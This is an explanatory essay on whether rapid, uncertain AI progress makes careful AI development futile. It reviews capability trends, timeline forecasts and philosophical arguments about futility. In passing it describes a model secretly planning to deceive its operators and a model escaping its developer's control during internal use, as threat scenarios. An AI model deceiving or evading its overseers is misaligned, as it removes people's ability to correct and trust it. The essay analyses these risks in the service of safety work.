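# Does fast and uncertain AI progress make responsible development futile?

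## What the question means and how much time forecasts leave

Responsible AI development means building AI while accepting delay or other sacrifices to reduce serious harm. It includes safety research, testing before release, protecting systems from theft, decisions to withhold a system, outside scrutiny and support for binding rules. Some well-informed forecasters expect AI that can change civilisation to arrive within a few years, and no single researcher, company or government controls when it does. People who do this work, or are considering it, often encounter doubt about whether being careful is worthwhile if such AI is coming soon whatever they do.

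In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) collects several similar warnings, but reports that most people in the small AI safety community still think such disasters are more likely in a few years than in a few months.

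Christiano's warning concerns the frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They may build transformative AI, a term the philosopher Toby Ord uses in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* for AI that changes civilisation. Examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned and AI that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. AI takeover means that humans lose control over the future to AI systems. A system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, and research towards this goal is also called alignment. Ord chose his threshold for transformative AI because its arrival would probably disrupt whatever was due to mature later, so most plans need to produce results before then.

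Many people expect the last stretch of AI development to go quickly because of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines this loosely as the process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a stricter sense, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor with no human involved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, meant the loose sense when he wrote that the process is starting across the industry, and nobody has shown the strict one. Even in the loose sense, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a more capable model does more of the research, so the next model arrives sooner and people have less time to check each model before it helps build another.

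In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without ending development. Amodei argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Someone who thinks careful work is futile has to reject the claim that this extra time could help so much.

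### Three claims that sound alike

"It won't work" can mean three things, which are easier to tell apart with some notation. Let *p* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if people do careful work, and *q* the chance if they do not.

The mildest claim is that success is unlikely, meaning that *p* is low. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 10% with careful work (*p*) and 5% without it (*q*). Catastrophe is likely either way, but careful work doubles the chance of avoiding it, so it may still be worth doing.

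The futility claim is that *p* minus *q* is so close to zero that the effort achieves nothing worth having. This claim doesn't depend on pessimism. If alignment turned out to be easy, *p* and *q* might both be 95%, and careful work would be just as futile as if both were 2%. The claim is also hard to satisfy, because few people would dismiss even a one-point reduction in the risk of permanently losing human control, though one point is tiny compared with the error in any forecast of AI. Careful work may also prevent lesser harms, such as large cyberattacks, even if loss of control never becomes a threat.

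Some critics go further and hold that caution does harm, so that *p* is lower than *q*. They might argue that careful companies lose ground to careless ones. This contradicts the futility claim, although people often assert both together. If caution can make the outcome worse, then conduct affects the outcome, and better-chosen conduct might improve it.

Fast progress bears most directly on the first claim, because less time plausibly lowers *p*. Futility follows only if the remaining time is too short for effort to change the odds at all, and how plausible that is depends partly on how much time remains.

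### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of speed comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve for each model,

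success probability = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the time a human needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half at zero. The horizon *h* is therefore the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The time horizon has risen steeply. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From 2019 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every four.

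Even forecasters who know the measure well have underestimated how fast it would rise. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon already halfway to that figure. With ten months of the year left, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

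A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it would take a capable newcomer, such as a contractor who has never seen the project. It does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score.

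The latest values are also imprecise because the best models failed very few of METR's tasks, and METR needs enough failures to find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

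Two re-analyses from the autumn help show which parts of METR's time horizon trend are reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the rate of growth is more reliable than any recent value. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold, which means that equal steps on the chart do not represent equal achievements.

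A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, doesn't depend on METR's task list. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates it by combining results from many tests into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch put GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150; in September 2026 it put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. The best score has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, which is faster than before. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that each doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success has come with a rise of about five points. At that ratio, 14 points a year corresponds to nearly three doublings, or one about every four months. This agrees with METR's trend, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the ratio comes from METR's measurements.

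### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

By the summer of 2026, most forecasts were already based on steady growth of this kind, but progress at one company, Anthropic, may have sped up. On 5 November, after 11 weeks inside the company, METR staff reported that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks had sped up by a factor of about two, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in AI research.

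Readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. METR also listed weaknesses, which Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026): the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

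The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train a model, did not cause the acceleration. Both findings could be partly right, since money also buys staff and experiments. There is still credible evidence that AI has sped up research at one leading developer, but nobody outside the company can check by how much.

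Evidence from daily work suggests that AI agents are less capable than benchmarks indicate. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The 50% horizon on these tasks would therefore be at or just under two to four hours, well below the 12 hours that METR had estimated for a model released in February. Naam, who prefers a stricter standard of 80% success, calculates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, compared with several hours on benchmarks.

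Naam concludes that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He has a strong case on the level of ability, but the rate of progress is harder to settle. He notes that under exponential growth even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months each. He replies that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks has grown much more slowly than the forecasts implied. But the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents complete still doubled in seven months.

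Models may still lack judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's next round of measurements, which used longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but they have no such check for choosing a research direction. The largest single disagreement behind the forecasts is probably whether skill at automatically checkable work carries over to other work.

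### What the forecasters expect, and of what

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a specified kind of AI arrives. People often reduce it to one year and leave out which kind of AI they mean, which is a bad habit because the kinds differ a great deal.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a scenario in which AI research is automated and superintelligence follows within the year. The group published its newest dates on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. It published its latest results in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to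 contribute.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
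| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system": one system passes harder tests, including a long conversation with hostile judges and the assembly of a model car | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI: able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 | Early 2026 |
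| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

The forecasts differ partly because they define the event differently. The institute's definition requires AI to succeed in every ordinary office occupation, and a company could have superhuman AI researchers while AI still fell short in one of them. The Metaculus questions are less demanding in some respects, since a system might pass a fixed set of tests without changing civilisation. But definitions don't explain the whole spread. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding as the institute's event on cognitive work, yet the AI Futures Project gives it a substantial chance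 of arriving two decades before the expert median.

The dates in the expert survey are also later than they first appear, because they assume the event happens before 2100. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by then that it has happened. Combining the two medians gives a rough chance of 40% by 2050. However, the institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and its survey came half a year before METR's report on Anthropic.

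The November forecast is weak in a different way, because it relies more on METR's Anthropic report than on any other source, and readers cannot inspect most of that report's evidence. The forecast used several methods, which gave central dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods extend the same recent trends or start from METR's estimate, so an error there would move their dates together, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter follows AI week by week, accepts the direction of the change but does not go as far as the forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half.

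The AI Futures Project expects these systems in 2027 *assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown*, and in the same post it calls for a pause or for pacing. Because the forecast assumes no such slowdown, it cannot show that slowing down is pointless. Companies did pause some work in 2026, so the assumption may not hold.

### Forecasts that moved in opposite directions

Past revisions are a reason to treat any single forecast year as tentative. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has moved his forecasts both earlier and later. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, noted that his median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while his team was writing *AI 2027*. The intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in capability that follows once AI automates AI research. By early 2026, his median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was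 2030, with a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

Forecasts then shortened. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because METR's horizons had grown faster than expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but three months later they expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's report. A surprise that large may mean that progress has sped up, but it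 also shows how little their model had established.

Sceptics of early arrival have also revised their forecasts. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI and one of the best-known sceptics, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, but between 2023 and early 2026 his forecasts moved earlier while Kokotajlo's moved later. Over five years, the average Metaculus forecast for general AI fell from about 50 years away to about 5. People who once used "long timelines" to mean that such AI would not appear for 30 years now often use the phrase to mean 10 or 20.

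Ord responds to this disagreement by arguing for plans that cover a broad range of dates. His own 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. The November evidence is a good reason to put more probability on the earlier dates in such a range, and anyone who gives negligible weight to 2027 or 2028 has to justify discounting measured growth that has repeatedly outpaced expert forecasts. Transformative AI is credible within a few years, but a wait of decades is still credible too, because AI systems lack judgement that research seems to need, they do worse on real work than on tests, and the strongest sign of acceleration comes from one company's partly hidden data.

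## The arguments for futility and what each must assume

A short timeline does not by itself make responsible development futile. Five further premises are offered for that conclusion: somebody will build transformative AI whatever anyone else does; a careless developer will replace any careful one that stops; making AI safe will take more years than remain; the point of no return has passed; and the future is too uncertain for anyone to know what helps. Each argument succeeds only if the chance of avoiding catastrophe is practically the same with careful work (*p*) as without it (*q*).

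### Somebody will build it anyway

Many companies and several governments want transformative AI, and none of them can stop all the others, so somebody will build it. People conclude from this that it makes no difference how careful anyone is.

The premises are only about whether somebody builds AI. To reach a conclusion about what happens afterwards, the argument must also assume that the result will be the same however people build it. People rarely state this assumption.

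Ancient philosophers called a similar argument the idle argument, and Cicero recorded it in *de Fato* (*On Fate*, 44 BC). The argument is that if you are ill and fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, a doctor cannot help, so there is no point in seeing one. Cicero remarks that anyone who followed this argument would do nothing all their life.

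Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher, believed that everything happens by fate, but he replied that some events are fated only in combination with others. Laius may have been fated to father Oedipus, but he cannot have been fated to do so whether or not he slept with a woman. In the same way, a patient may be fated both to see the doctor and to recover as a result. Even someone certain that AI will turn out well cannot conclude that safety work is unnecessary, since that work might be the reason it turns out well.

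Philosophers have not all accepted this reply. Cicero reports that Carneades, a critic of the Stoics, rejected it and argued that if earlier causes produce everything, nothing is in our power. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one later version of the idle argument as a real problem for the Stoics. But that dispute is about whether choice means anything in a world ruled by fate, while doubts about AI safety are about ordinary causes. Chrysippus shows only that an outcome that is certain can still depend on what people do, not that any particular treatment works.

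*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives causal reasons to think that responsible development can reduce the risk of disaster. It rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. Whether criminals can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether anyone holds it back when something looks wrong.

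Amodei has a commercial interest in this view, since it justifies his company's existence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, complains that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that his worries have not led him to delay the company's stock market listing. Yet Karpf also writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. Both men think that people can steer AI development, though they disagree about who should. Amodei's examples give good reason to believe that *p* and *q* differ. They give much less support to his claim that the right choices can make the risks very small, which would require *p* to be close to 100%.

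The hidden premise would be false if two systems of similar ability, one built carefully and one carelessly, behaved differently in dangerous situations. It would gain support if careful training stopped making any difference once systems became capable enough. Some people expect this, for reasons given below under the argument about time.

### If a careful developer stops, a careless one takes its place

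A narrower argument is that a careful developer achieves nothing by stopping, because its customers, investors and staff go elsewhere and a careless rival soon reaches the same capability.

The argument that a careless developer would replace a careful one assumes that care improves the outcome. It can therefore show at most that *abstaining* is futile, not that building carefully is. Amodei uses a version of it to defend staying in the race. He thinks stopping is undesirable partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Whether a careful company should stay in then depends on how much safer it is than its rivals and how much its presence speeds up everyone's development.

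*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 1975) examined the excuse that someone else will do the harm anyway, before anyone applied it to AI. Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody in his country did this research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover notes that almost any wrongdoer could say the same, even a hired killer, since someone else is always willing to do that work. He still takes the excuse seriously because he judges acts by their consequences, and an act that really changes nothing has no bad consequences.

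Glover rejects the common reply "what if everyone did that?" A full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that someone equally qualified is waiting to take the job, and if everyone took such jobs only in those circumstances, the result would be no worse. Ignoring what others will do can also be disastrous. A country in a balance of terror might disarm on the principle that every country should, and then be destroyed because no other country did. A company considering stopping AI development alone has a similar problem.

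Glover finds a better reply in the side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for more useful research, which the person who takes the job might never have done. His refusal may lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and it leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects build on themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. When a small party gains votes, others start to think it can win. One person's act may help start or stop a spiral, although it is hard to predict where one will begin.

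Amodei's "Race to the Top" claims that a careful company can set off an upward spiral, improving its rivals' conduct as well as its own. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But this is his account of his own strategy, and he admits that while Anthropic has the most influence when it leads, leading also speeds up the field.

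Glover accepts that side effects are not always decisive. A scientist with little reputation, a large family and no other prospects might change nothing by refusing. The replacement argument works only if replacement is almost perfect. The rival must reach the same capability just as soon and with no more care, and the decision to stop must not influence anyone else. A long gap between the leader and its nearest rival would refute the argument, as would evidence that competitors or legislators respond when one company holds back.

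Individual researchers sometimes make the related argument that even if safety work matters, one person's share is too small to count. Glover replies with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. The following week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit did a hundredth of the total harm.

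The same reasoning applies to benefits. If a thousand researchers together cut a risk by one percentage point, their average share is a thousandth of a point. All-or-nothing outcomes are different. For example, an extra vote for a law changes nothing unless it decides the result. But voters seldom know whether the result will be that close, and they have more reason to vote when the result is more uncertain.

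Some people would refuse to build dangerous AI even if they knew that refusing changed nothing. Glover connects this attitude with the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who held that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on Glover's paper, makes a similar point about fairness, that it may be wrong to leave one's share of a task to others even when this burdens nobody. These may be good reasons to act, but they do not answer the futility claim, which is only about outcomes.

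### Safety needs more years than remain

The argument about time assumes that making transformative AI safe takes more years than remain and that unfinished safety work is useless. If both assumptions are true, safety work done before the deadline will not help.

Fast progress is a reason to believe that few years remain, but the argument for futility must also assume that unfinished work is worthless, and the speed of progress has no bearing on that. The assumption holds if alignment research is like a bridge, which is useless when half built, but not if it is like a vaccination programme, which protects many people even when half complete.

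Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, thinks it is more like the bridge. In his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity" he imagines researchers who look inside a model and find signs that it may be planning to deceive its operators. Their managers ask what to do, but nobody knows how to build a system that would not do the same. The evidence is uncertain and rivals are close behind, so the managers carry on, and soon the warning sign disappears. In this scenario, the researchers' real progress on detecting deception achieves nothing.

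The story is plausible, but it depends on the managers as much as on the science. The same partial research would have been valuable if the managers had committed to stopping or a law had forced them to. Unfinished alignment work is therefore worth more when someone has the power and the will to act on a warning.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that careful building fails with present methods, but they do not conclude that all effort is futile. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they want a government-enforced global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. A reader's comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy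 Update* similarly argues that if researchers cannot speed up alignment, people have to slow down capabilities; the number of years left is partly up to people.

Amodei, by contrast, believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether methods that work on today's models will still work on systems able to outwit their overseers. Nobody can test this directly until such systems exist. Experiments on weaker models provide indirect evidence by showing whether a few months' work reduces dangerous behaviour and whether the reduction lasts as models improve.

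The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a different premise, that few years remain. They argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will not transform the world quickly, because organisations and laws take decades to adapt to a new capability. AI agents achieve less in daily work than on benchmarks, which supports this view as it applies to the economy. But some dangers might begin inside a frontier developer. A model could escape its developer's control during internal use, before hospitals and banks adopt it. How reassuring their argument is therefore depends on whether the worst dangers require widespread adoption.

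Even if the deadline is close, nobody knows how long the necessary safety work will take, and a single best guess can mislead. Suppose four years remain and the work is equally likely to take three years or fifteen. It has a 50% chance of finishing in time, although the average of nine years makes it look hopeless.

### The point of no return has passed

Another argument is that some past event, perhaps the start of a race that nobody can now stop, has already settled the outcome, and nothing people do from here on can change it. Some safety researchers have written essays asking whether they have already lost.

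An AI takeover would be a point of no return, but earlier events are harder to classify. People can lose one good option, such as starting alignment research ten years sooner, and still have others. To support futility, the argument has to show that no remaining decision about training, security, release or law would change the odds of catastrophe. A single later decision that clearly lowered the risk would refute that claim, and it is hard to see what could prove it before a catastrophe happened.

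The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. People who carry on after the point has passed waste their effort, but people who give up before then lose whatever chance remained. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the point has passed, and thinks that their field's work would raise the chance of survival by two percentage points if it has not. The expected effect of the work is then 0.2 points, which is ten times smaller than if the point had certainly not passed, but not zero.

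### What effort is worth when the odds are very low

"Death with Dignity" is a well-known attempt to say what people should do when they think survival is nearly impossible. Yudkowsky published it on April Fools' Day with a partly joking title, but he meant the reasoning seriously. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and proposed that people instead aim to help it die with more dignity, which he measured by humanity's log-odds of survival.

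If the chance of success is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

*L* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Solving for *p* gives the S-shaped logistic curve:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)).

The slope of this curve is the amount by which *p* rises for each unit of log-odds. Differentiating gives

d*p*/d*L* = e^(−*L*)/(1 + e^(−*L*))² = *p*(1 − *p*).

A small gain in log-odds, *d*, therefore raises the chance of success by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. A gain of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.1. Yudkowsky counts in bits. One bit doubles the odds, a gain of about 0.69, which is too large for the approximation, so the last column below gives exact values.

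| Chance of success before the effort | Added by a log-odds gain of 0.1 | Added by doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 points | 16.7 points |
| 5% | about 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 1.0 point |

The same gain in log-odds raises the probability of success about 25 times less at 1% than at 50%, but it always raises it somewhat, because *p*(1 − *p*) is zero only when success is impossible or certain. To establish futility, someone who puts the odds at 1% must therefore also show that the work leaves the log-odds unchanged. The gain is just as small at 99%, and effort matters most when the probability is near 50%. Yudkowsky writes that he worked hardest when he thought the chance was around 50%, and that he later eased off.

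The formula converts a gain in log-odds into a gain in probability, but it does not give the size of the gain in log-odds. A project that would add 0.1 to the log-odds of survival when the chance of survival is 50% may add much less when the chance is 1%. For instance, if survival requires several breakthroughs, progress on one may be of little use until the others arrive.

Whether the remaining effect justifies the effort depends on the stakes and on what else people could do with their time. With about 8 billion people alive, a gain of 0.1 percentage points at 1% odds is 8 million expected lives. If 10,000 people working for a year produced that gain, each would save 800 expected lives. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, each would still save eight, which is more than most jobs achieve. But the work saves nobody if the true gain is zero, and it increases expected deaths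 if the gain is negative.

Calculations like this one can make almost any project look worthwhile, because a tiny invented probability multiplied by billions of lives is still a large number. A project therefore needs a believable account of how it would help. Yudkowsky warns against a related mistake, which is to reason that everyone is doomed unless your plan works, so you may as well assume it will. People who make several such assumptions end up planning for a world very unlike the real one, and their desperate schemes can do damage.

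In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish finds the talk of dignity depressing and doubts it would help him raise the log-odds of survival, even if that is the right goal. He proposes "playing to your outs" instead, a phrase from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win a losing hand.

### Nobody can know what helps

According to the argument from uncertainty, the effects of today's actions on a world with transformative AI are so hard to predict that any action may do as much harm as good, and people therefore have no reason to expect careful work to improve the outcome. This argument does not depend on pessimism.

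The argument from uncertainty holds only if we can't tell whether an action would help or harm, and the reasons on each side balance. Uncertainty about the size of the effect isn't enough, because someone with no idea whether a safeguard will cut a risk by 1% or by 30% can still have good reason to install it. The argument also assumes that the reasons balance for every available action. If they did, that would undermine the case for racing ahead as much as the case for caution.

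It is unclear whether some actions reduce risk or increase it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that selfish developers who value their own survival should be willing to take greater risks than would be best for humanity. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk, since developers who feel safer may release dangerous systems sooner. Another example is the tension Amodei describes between leading the industry and speeding it up. In both cases, though, the possible harm has an identifiable cause, so people can look for evidence of it. For instance, they can check whether developers move faster when they have better safeguards.

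Other kinds of work become more useful as uncertainty grows. Testing a model before release helps people find out which danger they face, which is most useful when they do not know. Protecting a model from theft keeps later choices open in a wide range of futures. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, take a similar approach to policy. They identify distinctive features of a world with superintelligence and work out which considerations those features should make more important to policymakers, without predicting one particular future. One practical measure that helps in many plausible futures and does serious harm in few is enough to refute the argument from uncertainty.

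### The separate claim that caution does harm

Critics who move from "nobody knows what helps" to "caution will backfire" have changed their argument. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988), a lecture that the economist Albert Hirschman later expanded into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), distinguishes three recurring arguments against reforms since the French Revolution. The futility thesis is that a reform will change nothing beneath the surface, the perversity thesis is that it will produce the opposite of what its supporters want, and the jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger an earlier, valued achievement.

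Hirschman observed that it is difficult to argue for futility and perversity at once, so different critics usually make the two arguments. A person cannot consistently claim both that a pause in AI development would change nothing and that it would let a reckless rival win.

Classifying an argument in this way does not refute it. Mises Review, a libertarian journal, objects that almost anyone who shares a reform's aims but opposes the reform will make one of Hirschman's three arguments. The objection is fair, and some reforms do backfire. Hirschman says that critics of any political view may use the futility and perversity theses. His distinction is useful mainly because it shows what each critic has to prove.

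The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a careful case that delay has a high price. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, or about 1,400 years if it succeeds and keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it immediately raises average life expectancy when

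(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

That figure comes from a model that compares launching now with never launching and counts only people who are already alive. The model treats a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life as slightly better than a certain 40 years. Bostrom says at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that judging the best date would mean weighing other important factors, including the risk to humanity's whole future. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

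In Bostrom's later models, safety improves while people wait to launch, and the best delay depends on the initial risk and how fast safety improves. When the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible. Higher risks justify longer waits, typically of less than ten years. The longest waits come when safety improves fairly slowly, because fast progress soon removes the danger and very slow progress makes waiting pointless. If the risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, the best choice in the model is never to launch, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about present methods.

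At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.8% of those alive. If, on these terms, a successful launch would have saved all of them and the chance of success is 50%, a year of delay must raise that chance by roughly 0.4 percentage points to break even in lives. If the death rate were instead a constant 2.5% a year, which would leave people an average of 40 years to live, the delay would have to raise the chance of success by about 1.25 points.

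If Amodei is right that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, the gain would be many times larger than either figure, and even people who care only about those now alive could favour a delay. If developers spent that time making models more capable and learned little about controlling them, the same calculation would count against delaying. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

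## How to divide effort when the arrival date is unknown

A five-year project is worth little if transformative AI arrives in two years, and a plan for the next eighteen months may waste a good opportunity if AI takes twenty years to arrive. Nobody knows the date, so people need a way to compare plans across many possible dates. The usual rule weights each date by its probability and by its leverage, which is the expected good that a unit of effort does if AI arrives then:

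expected value of effort = Σ P(*t*) × leverage(*t*),

where the sum runs over every possible arrival date *t*.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives within three years and an 80% chance that it arrives later, but a year of work does five times as much good in the early case. The early case contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 and the late case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so more than half of the work's expected value comes from the less likely case.

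This makes the futility claim harder to defend. It may be true that nobody can do anything useful if AI arrives in 2027, but that sets leverage to zero for only one date. Effort is worthless overall only if leverage is about zero at every plausible arrival date, or if the harm it does at some dates cancels the good it does at others.

### Early answers from 2014 and 2015

In 2014, many experts thought human-level AI was decades away. When 174 of them were surveyed, their median estimate for when it would have a 50% chance of having arrived was 2040. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked what kinds of work people should do in the meantime to reduce existential risks, which are those that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential.

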